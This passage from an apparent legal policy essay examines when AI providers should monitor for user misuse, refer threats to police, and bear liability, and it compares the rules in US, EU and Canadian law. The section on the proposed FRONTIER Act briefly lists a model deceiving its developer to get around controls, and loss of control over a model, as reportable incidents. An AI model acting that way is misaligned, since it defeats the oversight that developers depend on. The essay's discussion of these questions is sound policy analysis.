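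Canada's federal privacy law is more flexible. It allows a company to disclose personal information without consent to anyone who needs it because of an emergency that threatens someone's life, health or security. That can include the person in danger. The company must then tell the user about the disclosure in writing.

The EU goes further. Article 18 of the Digital Services Act requires a company that hosts users' material to promptly tell the authorities about information that makes it suspect a crime threatening someone's life or safety. Suspicion is a much lower standard than OpenAI's "credible and imminent planning". However, a private chatbot conversation may not count as hosted material.

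### The one clear duty to report

Under US law (18 U.S.C. § 2258A), a provider with actual knowledge of an apparent offense involving child sexual abuse material must report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children as soon as reasonably possible. It must then preserve the contents of the report for a year. The largest providers face fines of up to $850,000 for a first knowing and willful failure to report.

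The same section says that providers don't have to monitor users or search for this material. One reason is that if the government forced companies to search, courts might treat them as government agents, and defendants could challenge the evidence as the product of an unconstitutional search without a warrant.

A provider can lawfully decide not to scan images. But if a customer reported a particular image and a manager told staff not to open the report, a court could treat that as willful blindness, and so as knowledge.

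OpenAI does search, and it made 126,597 of these reports in the first half of 2026, about 700 a day, according to its *Trust & transparency*. The reporting statute uses the definition of a provider from the laws on electronic communications, so a ruling that ChatGPT falls outside the Stored Communications Act could also cast doubt on whether OpenAI has to report.

### How thresholds changed in 2026

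According to Gizmodo, OpenAI's earlier rule allowed reviewers to report a user who posed an imminent threat to others. O'Leary's letter says the company has since made its criteria more flexible, because a user may be dangerous without discussing "the target, means, and timing" of an attack. Mental-health and behavioral experts now help with difficult cases. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) still requires an "imminent and credible risk" before the company notifies the police, so OpenAI has changed only the evidence it needs to establish that risk.

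The date of this change could matter in court. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had brought in outside experts "several months ago", which would have been before the shooting. Global News asked exactly when the changes took effect and got no answer. Federal courts generally don't let plaintiffs use safety improvements made after an injury to prove negligence, but the rule doesn't cover earlier improvements. If the new criteria were in place by January, the families can ask why OpenAI didn't apply them to accounts it had already banned.

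In March, Solomon similarly asked OpenAI to go back over every message it had flagged in the past year and reconsider whether to refer it to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*). Any provider that lowers its referral threshold should do at least part of this, starting with the cases that only just missed the old threshold.

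In July, OpenAI said it would also notify parents with linked accounts when a teenager breaks its rules on violence (Moon (2026), in *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off*). Telling a parent is gentler than sending the police, but the parent may also be in danger, as at Tumbler Ridge.

OpenAI made more than 200 police referrals in the third quarter of 2026, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*. That averages more than two a day for a service with hundreds of millions of users. The total doesn't show how many of the people referred were dangerous or, without earlier figures for comparison, how much the threshold for referral has fallen. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) notes that OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027.

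Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, counts two Claude conversations that Anthropic voluntarily reported to police within six weeks. In one, a user allegedly threatened the company's chief executive. Brinsa found no published threshold for either report.

Governments have mostly put pressure on providers. In February Canada's justice minister, Sean Fraser, threatened to legislate unless OpenAI changed its approach quickly (BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police*). The government also reconvened an expert panel on online harms, according to The Logic. *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* (Owen and Hayes, 2026) urged ministers to cover chatbots in a new version of a bill that died in Parliament in 2025.

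California and New York passed laws in 2025 that require operators of companion chatbots to have procedures for users who express thoughts of suicide, such as referring them to a crisis line. Those laws don't cover when a provider should call the police about a threat to someone else.

### What a low threshold costs

A rule of calling the police whenever a user seems dangerous would also apply to thousands of people who were angry, ill or writing fiction, though after a shooting nearly everyone wishes the company had called. In the earlier example, a provider that reported every account its reviewers still suspected would send police to about 200 harmless people to reach 86 dangerous ones. Some of the harmless people would be in a mental-health crisis, when the arrival of armed officers can itself be dangerous.

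The police might also stop paying attention to referrals. They can manage two a day, spread over many countries, but a hundred times as many would recreate the problem banks caused with suspicious activity reports, where urgent reports can get lost among those filed defensively.

Users may also stop confiding in the chatbot. Two ChatGPT users have brought a proposed class action alleging that OpenAI misled them about privacy while "strangers" at outside companies reviewed millions of conversations (Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*). A man who fantasizes about violence may keep quiet if he learns that writing about it may bring the police, and then the chatbot can't try to steer him toward help.

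There is some evidence of this effect in therapy. The economist Griffin Edwards estimated in 2014 that state laws requiring therapists to warn had increased homicides by about 5%, possibly because patients stopped talking about violence or therapists avoided risky patients. That is one study comparing states, and people may treat a chatbot differently from a therapist, but it is a good reason not to assume that more warnings mean fewer deaths.

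A provider can reduce these problems by setting a low threshold for expert review and a higher one for calling the police. It should also consider both how likely the harm is and how severe it would be. A 10% chance that someone will kill several people deserves a faster response than a 60% chance that someone will punch another person.

Imminence is a better guide to how quickly a provider should act than to whether it should act, because people don't always say when they plan to attack. Van Rootselaar attacked about eight months after OpenAI banned her first account. If OpenAI had called the police early, they might have intervened before there was an emergency, or they might have visited once and closed the file.

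### A record of the decision

Whatever a provider decides, it should write down its reasons before anyone knows how the story ends. Suppose a user has spent three evenings describing a shooting at a warehouse, and says he is writing a novel:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Evidence | May 4–6: 31 messages about shooting people at a named warehouse. He says he lost his job there in April |
| Likelihood | 5–15%. The workplace and the grievance seem real; the novel has no plot or characters |
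| Severity | Several deaths |
| Imminence | He gives no date, but says he owns a rifle |
| Possible victims | The warehouse's staff; he names nobody |
| What each reviewer recommended | Both reviewers: tell the police. Company lawyer: wait for a more specific threat |
| Who decided, when and why | Head of investigations, May 7, 9 a.m.: tell the police. An attack is unlikely, but he may have the means and many people could die |
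| What the provider disclosed | The warehouse messages and his account details, but not his unrelated medical questions |
| Other steps | Staff preserved the records, then banned the account and blocked new ones using the same phone number |
| When to look again | If he returns, the police ask for more, or the provider changes its criteria |

The likelihood will be a rough guess, but a range makes disagreements easier to see. If one reviewer writes 1% and another writes 40%, a third person should read the messages before anyone closes the file.

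Each reviewer's recommendation should stay in the record even if a manager overrules it. If OpenAI kept such a record in June 2025, it should show whether two reviewers asked to contact the Canadian authorities and, if they did, who refused.

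## Choosing a rule under which looking pays

A provider that looks for misuse creates evidence of what it knew. If the law penalizes only knowledge, a rival that never looks may face less legal risk. The intent-only rule in *Cox* protects both companies, so neither has a legal reason to look.

### What ignorance is worth

Suppose that misuse of a provider's model causes $100 million of harm a year. Monitoring would cost the provider $5 million and uncover the misuse behind $80 million of the harm. It would prevent $60 million of that $80 million. The other $20 million of harm would still occur even though staff had found the accounts, perhaps because gangs came back under new names.

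If a provider is liable only for harm it actually knew about, looking for misuse costs it $25 million, with $5 million going to monitoring and $20 million to the known harm it didn't stop. Not looking costs it nothing, although monitoring would prevent $60 million of harm for $5 million. Even a provider that stopped everything it found would be $5 million worse off than one that didn't look.

If willful blindness also counts as knowledge, a provider that doesn't look risks paying for the full $100 million. Looking costs $25 million, a quarter of that, so it pays only if the chance of proving willful blindness is above 25%. That chance is close to zero for Birch, the imaginary provider that never kept logs because its first customers were hospitals. The threat works mainly on companies that have already been warned about a particular customer.

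Now suppose the law requires monitoring and gives a provider that does it properly a safe harbor from claims over the remaining harm. Looking costs $5 million. If regulators catch and penalize half of the providers that don't look, any penalty above $10 million makes looking cheaper.

| Rule | Cost of looking | Cost of not looking | When looking pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual knowledge only | $25 million | Nothing | Never |
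| Actual knowledge or willful blindness | $25 million | $100 million × chance of proof | Chance of proof above 25% |
| Duty to look, with a safe harbor | $5 million | Penalty × chance of being caught | Expected penalty above $5 million |

These figures assume that the provider cares only about money, that victims always sue and win when it knew about the misuse, and that the misuse it stops doesn't move elsewhere. Real companies also look for misuse to protect their reputations and keep customers. After *Taamneh*, victims will often lose even when a provider knew something about the misuse. If they recovered only a tenth of the known harm, looking would still cost the provider $7 million, compared with nothing for not looking.

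### Liability after notice

Basing liability on outside complaints can limit the problem, because a provider can't avoid them by switching off its own filters. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a sufficiently precise notice can give a host actual knowledge of illegal material, which it must then remove promptly to keep its protection from liability. Article 7 adds that a host doesn't lose this protection merely because it investigates in good faith. But the host can still lose protection for illegal material that it finds and leaves up, so the article doesn't help with the $20 million in the example.

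The US Take It Down Act of 2025 covers intimate images published without the subject's consent, including AI-generated ones. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this duty. It applies mainly to services that carry material that users post, so it fits Grok's images on X much better than images a separate chatbot app gives privately to one user.

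The best argument for notice rules is that the provider only has to examine the items identified in complaints, rather than read everyone's conversations. These rules work poorly for crimes in which the victim never sees the provider's part. A hospital that receives a ransom note can't tell which company's model wrote it, so it doesn't know whom to notify.

These rules also fit generative AI awkwardly. In *Liability of Generative AI for Outputs*, Feng argues that the EU's protection for hosts doesn't directly cover a model's answers, because the user neither supplies them nor asks the provider to store them. Feng proposes a similar rule under German law for outputs that infringe copyright or personality rights, for example by falsely accusing someone. The company running an AI application would normally have to act after a notice from the person affected or a trusted third party, and might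 have to monitor riskier applications even without one. Companies that supply the underlying model to other businesses wouldn't have to search for specific infringements.

That exemption makes sense for a supplier that can't see individual users, but in extortion cases it might excuse the only company able to notice that the same gang is using five different apps.

False notices are another problem. People have invented lawsuits and court judgments to persuade internet companies to remove truthful information about them. An AI provider that closed accounts based on a complaint alone would give businesses an easy way to disrupt a competitor.

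### Reason to know and failure to prevent

A reason-to-know rule goes further than a notice rule because it covers everything in the company's files, including complaints that nobody read properly. But a company can limit what the rule covers by keeping few records. Suppose complaints would have alerted a reasonable reader to $30 million of the harm. Ignoring them would cost the company $30 million, slightly more than the $25 million cost of looking. If the complaints covered only $10 million of the harm, the company would do better not to look.

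British law deals with companies that keep few records by making them responsible for having procedures to prevent certain crimes. A company commits an offense if someone associated with it, such as an employee or agent, pays a bribe to win business for it. Prosecutors don't have to prove that any director knew. The company has a defense if it can prove that it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. Parliament created this offense in 2010 and later added similar ones for helping people evade tax and for fraud. The fraud offense, which took effect in September 2025, applies only to large organizations and allows a defense of reasonable procedures.

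Such a rule is appealing because staying ignorant doesn't help. A company that never assessed its risks will struggle to show that its procedures were reasonable, while one that looked carefully and missed something has a defense.

How well the rule works depends heavily on how prosecutors and juries treat companies that come forward. Skansen Interiors, a small London refurbishment company, investigated suspicious payments after a new chief executive arrived, and reported them to the police. Prosecutors charged the company anyway, and in 2018 a jury rejected its defense that its procedures had been adequate. By then Skansen was dormant and could not pay a fine, but other companies could reasonably conclude that reporting themselves was risky.

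These offenses also don't make an AI provider guilty of its customers' crimes, because an ordinary customer doesn't act on the provider's behalf. Extending them to customers would be a big step, because an employer chooses, trains and directs its staff, while a model provider may have millions of customers it has never spoken to. A legislature could limit the extension to customers with unusually powerful access, such as those using a model with fewer safeguards.

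### Negligence or strict liability?

A provider's monitoring can help its defense in a negligence suit. If a court accepts the monitoring in the example as reasonable care, looking costs the provider $5 million. A provider that doesn't look risks paying for the $60 million of harm that monitoring would have prevented, so looking pays if victims have more than about an 8% chance of proving their case. But if jurors also blame the provider for the $20 million of harm it found and failed to stop, the threshold rises to about 42%.

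In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main basis for suing developers. He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to hack a cryptocurrency wallet. Strict liability for misuse would make the developer pay for the theft, even though society wants the model to teach well. He argues that developers receive only part of the benefit their models create, so making them pay for all the harm would lead them to withhold useful abilities. Negligence lets a court ask whether providing the ability was reasonable.

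The legal scholar Gabriel Weil favors strict liability. According to Ramakrishnan, Weil argues that courts in negligence cases look for a precaution the developer should have taken, and current science may be unable to identify one for advanced AI. A victim may also be unable to show that another month of testing would have prevented the injury. Weil would use subsidies to address the lost benefits. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a dangerous model can itself be negligent, and that courts often relax the proof of causation once carelessness is clear. He doubts any government could design subsidies precise enough to make a developer give a particular useful answer rather than withhold it.

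Under strict liability, a provider pays whether or not it knew about the misuse. If victims can always trace the harm to the right model, looking costs the provider in the example $45 million ($5 million for monitoring and $40 million for the remaining harm), against $100 million for not looking. But suppose victims can trace only 10% of the harm when the provider keeps no logs, and half when it does. Not looking then costs $10 million and looking costs $25 million, so the provider has a financial reason to avoid creating evidence of causation.

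Ramakrishnan sees the same danger in decisions about releasing weights. A provider that runs a model on its own servers can log a cyberattacker's requests, but if the attacker downloads the model, victims may never be able to prove which model was used. Both liability rules reward releasing the weights in this respect, even though it is riskier, but under negligence the developer at least has to worry that a jury will find the release careless.

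Neither rule works well when the harm would bankrupt the company. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer with $5 billion in assets that might cause a $200 billion catastrophe, and lists three safety programs it could buy. The developer can't lose more than it owns, which changes its choice:

| Safety program | Risk of catastrophe | Program plus society's expected loss | Program plus developer's expected loss under strict liability |
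|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, $10 million | 1% | $2.01 billion | $60 million |
| Advanced, $50 million | 0.5% | $1.05 billion | $75 million |
| Comprehensive, $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million |

Society does best with the comprehensive program, but strict liability leads the developer to choose the basic one. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence gives the developer a better incentive, because extra precautions may persuade a jury that it wasn't at fault. On these figures, that holds only if courts accept less than the comprehensive program. If the advanced program were enough to avoid liability, the developer would pay $50 million for it rather than face $60 million in expected costs with the basic one. If courts required the comprehensive program, which costs $200 million, the developer would choose the basic program and risk liability.

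### Should a provider's own tests count against it?

*Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, 2023) raised this problem early. A company that keeps retraining its model to remove harmful answers makes those answers rarer, but the retraining may also show that it knew the model could produce them. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley warned that where liability requires at least recklessness, developers might prefer not to check what their models produce. They didn't want the law to reward systems "deliberately designed to keep blinders on".

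Their main answer was a safe harbor for companies that follow best practices. They also argued that a good-faith effort to remove false statements shouldn't make a provider liable if it wouldn't otherwise be. For defamation by AI, they would ask whether the developer had used standard methods to reduce the risk, rather than inquire into state of mind.

Later writers disagree about how much testing hurts the companies that do it. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, expect thorough safety records to reduce a responsible developer's liability. They cite interviews in which judges, lawyers and insurers said much the same about nuclear operators. They also note that American courts can find a whole industry careless. In a 1932 case, a court held a tugboat owner liable for lacking a working radio, even though tugboats commonly went without one. On that reasoning,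 a developer couldn't excuse skipping an important test by showing that its rivals skipped it too.

Ramakrishnan is less optimistic. He accepts that a company can use its tests to show reasonable care, but points out that the same records can help a plaintiff prove what caused the injury and that the company knew of the risk. Proof that it knew may lead to punitive damages as well as compensation.

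Both are probably right about different companies. A test report showing that a model gives working instructions for ransomware is good evidence of care if the developer fixes the problem before release, and is rightly good evidence against the developer if it releases the model unchanged.

Keeping test results out of court would remove the disincentive to test. Many American states similarly keep discussions in which hospital doctors review a colleague's mistakes out of malpractice trials. But secrecy would also hide some of the most important evidence. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself, alleges that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety testing into one week before releasing its GPT-4o model. OpenAI answers that it tested the model thoroughly. If the testing records were secret, neither side could use them to support its account.

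A better rule would let courts see the tests but limit what they can be used to prove. A report that a model can write ransomware would show that the provider knew of a hazard, but not that it knew a particular gang was using the model. Courts would also treat a provider that skipped a standard test as knowing what the test would have shown. If the same rule applied to monitoring in the example, a provider that didn't look would risk paying for the $80 million that monitoring would have uncovered. Looking would then pay if the chance of proving what it would have uncovered were above about 31%. It would be hard, though, to establish years later what a test nobody ran would have found.

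### What a safe harbor should require

In the example, a duty to look combined with a safe harbor gives providers the clearest incentive to look for misuse, if the safe harbor's conditions are strict. A safe harbor that required only paperwork would have protected TD Bank, which had written policies and a compliance officer but used software that did not monitor 92% of transactions.

A provider should have to show that an independent tester has measured what its monitoring misses, that it has enough reviewers for the alerts, and that somebody with authority acts on what the reviewers find. It should keep its protection if a gang it banned gets back in despite reasonable efforts, but not for any account that a manager kept open for the fee after reading the ransom notes.

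The strongest objection is that victims would bear the $40 million of harm that monitoring doesn't stop. Nuclear law offers a partial answer. Kierans and colleagues describe a 1957 US statute that caps the industry's liability for radiation accidents at the insurance available, so that victims receive at least that money quickly. Legislators could similarly make AI providers pay into a compensation fund. The payments should depend on a provider's size and not on how much misuse it reports, because otherwise providers would again have a financial reason not to look.

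Legislators could also adopt Ramakrishnan's suggestion of extra damages against a developer that loses a lawsuit and hadn't taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm, or hadn't hired independent investigators. If a provider that didn't look had to pay double, looking would pay under the willful blindness rule once the chance of proof passed 12.5% rather than 25%. Ramakrishnan doubts, though, that changes to liability can fully undo the incentive not to investigate, and concludes that the law must also require developers to investigate before anyone is hurt.

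### What the AI statutes require

The new AI laws do require some developers to look, but mostly for catastrophes.

The EU AI Act applies its strictest rules to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and it presumes that a model has this risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations. Providers of these models must assess and reduce such risks, and track and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine them for intentional or negligent breaches, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A voluntary code of practice, which helps companies show that they comply, covers misuse in areas such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

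California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. According to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 53 APCP analysis* (2025), the bill gives developers 15 days to report a critical incident, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent, and protects employees who report certain dangers. It covers only catastrophes involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, so an ordinary extortion gang falls well outside it. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but has a 72-hour reporting deadline.

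The leading federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. It would require the largest developers to publish safety plans, submit to outside audits and report critical incidents to a new official in the Commerce Department, according to a summary from Capitol Releases. The auditors would need a license, and under the bill's text they would assess a company's governance and risk monitoring as well as its written plan (U.S. House of Representatives, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

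*Congress moves at tech pace*, a blog post about the bill, says that developers would have 72 hours to report an incident and that three of the four kinds of incident require no harm. Rep. Trahan's office's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026) lists those three as unauthorized access to a model's weights, loss of control over a model, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. The fourth is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. A customer's misuse would usually be reportable only under that category, so a developer that caught a customer planning a biological attack might have nothing to report until somebody was hurt.

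The bill would also displace SB 53 and the RAISE Act. *Congress moves at tech pace* criticizes it for leaving out the whistleblower protections that were in an earlier draft. The omission matters because employees are often the first to know that a company has stopped looking for misuse.

| Law or bill | Status | Link to what the developer knew |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | In force; the code is voluntary | Fines require intent or negligence; the code's reporting deadlines run from awareness that the model was involved |
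| SB 53 | In force | The 15 days run from discovery of the incident |
| RAISE Act | From January 2027 | The version passed in 2025 counts from learning of the incident, or of facts supporting a reasonable belief in one |
| FRONTIER Act | Pending | The duties to publish a plan and undergo audits don't depend on knowledge |

None of these rules makes a developer liable for a customer's crime on the ground that it knew about the crime. Knowledge matters mainly for deadlines. That still leaves companies with an incentive not to look, though a weaker one, because a company that never investigates an incident may never "discover" it. The EU's separate duty to track incidents helps, as would New York's "reasonable belief" standard.

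Other federal proposals are less developed. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that Senate negotiators were considering a duty to design the most advanced models with the goal of preventing catastrophes, and a government power to block releases. No bill text had appeared by mid-September. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a House Democrat's draft that would make it easier for injured people to sue developers. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* would require some developers to report to the Commerce Secretary. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that one of the 11 bills would require incident reports and outside audits, but that none of them had reached the House floor by September 17.

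### The Fourth Amendment problem

A US law requiring providers to read customers' conversations would raise the same Fourth Amendment problem as a duty to scan for child abuse images, and could make it harder to convict any criminals the providers found. The amendment forbids unreasonable searches by the government but not by a private company acting for its own reasons, so courts have generally accepted evidence from providers that chose to scan.

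Strong encouragement may be enough to turn a private search into a government one. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court considered federal rules that allowed, but did not require, railroads to test workers for drugs and alcohol after certain safety violations. The Court still treated the tests as government searches, partly because the government had made clear that it wanted the tests and a share of the results. A safe harbor for monitoring might likewise turn AI providers' monitoring into a government search.

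The Court upheld the railroads' tests, however, because they were meant to prevent accidents, not to gather evidence for prosecutors. In *Ferguson v. City of Charleston* (2001), it ruled against a public hospital that tested pregnant patients for cocaine and gave the results to the police without the patients' consent. An AI law would be safer if it required providers to prevent harm, let them choose their methods, and had them send statistics to a civil regulator rather than conversations to the police.

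Banks mostly avoid this problem because the Supreme Court held in 1976 that customers have no protected expectation of privacy in their bank's records. Courts may treat chatbot conversations differently, because the Sixth Circuit appeals court held in 2010 that people can reasonably expect their stored emails to stay private. Identity checks and audits of a provider's staffing carry much less constitutional risk, because nobody has to read a customer's messages.

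### Privacy, small firms and open weights

A duty to look could be intrusive even if it were constitutional. Many people tell chatbots things they would not tell a friend, and a law that rewarded providers for finding more misuse would push them to read more. Legislators could limit this by requiring automated screening first, allowing human review only after a specific flag, and forbidding providers to use what reviewers read for advertising or training. Some misuse would go undetected as a result, which seems worth accepting for minor fraud but less so for biological weapons.

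Small firms have a good case for lighter duties. If monitoring costs $5 million whatever a provider's size, it can cost a small provider more than the harm it prevents. For example, if misuse of the provider's model causes $4 million of harm and monitoring stops 60% of it, monitoring prevents only $2.4 million of harm. SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. But gangs will look for the provider with the weakest checks, as launderers did when they chose TD Bank. A small provider could buy screening from a larger company. Any exemption should end when the small provider starts selling unusually dangerous capabilities.

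Monitoring may also drive criminals to open-weight models, which they can run unmonitored. In the example, if half of the stopped misuse resumed on those models, monitoring would still prevent $30 million of harm for $5 million. It would stop being worthwhile only if about 92% of the stopped misuse moved and did as much damage as before. A shift that large could happen with ransom notes, which many open-weight models can write. It is less likely for attacks that need the most capable models, as long as their developers don't release the weights.
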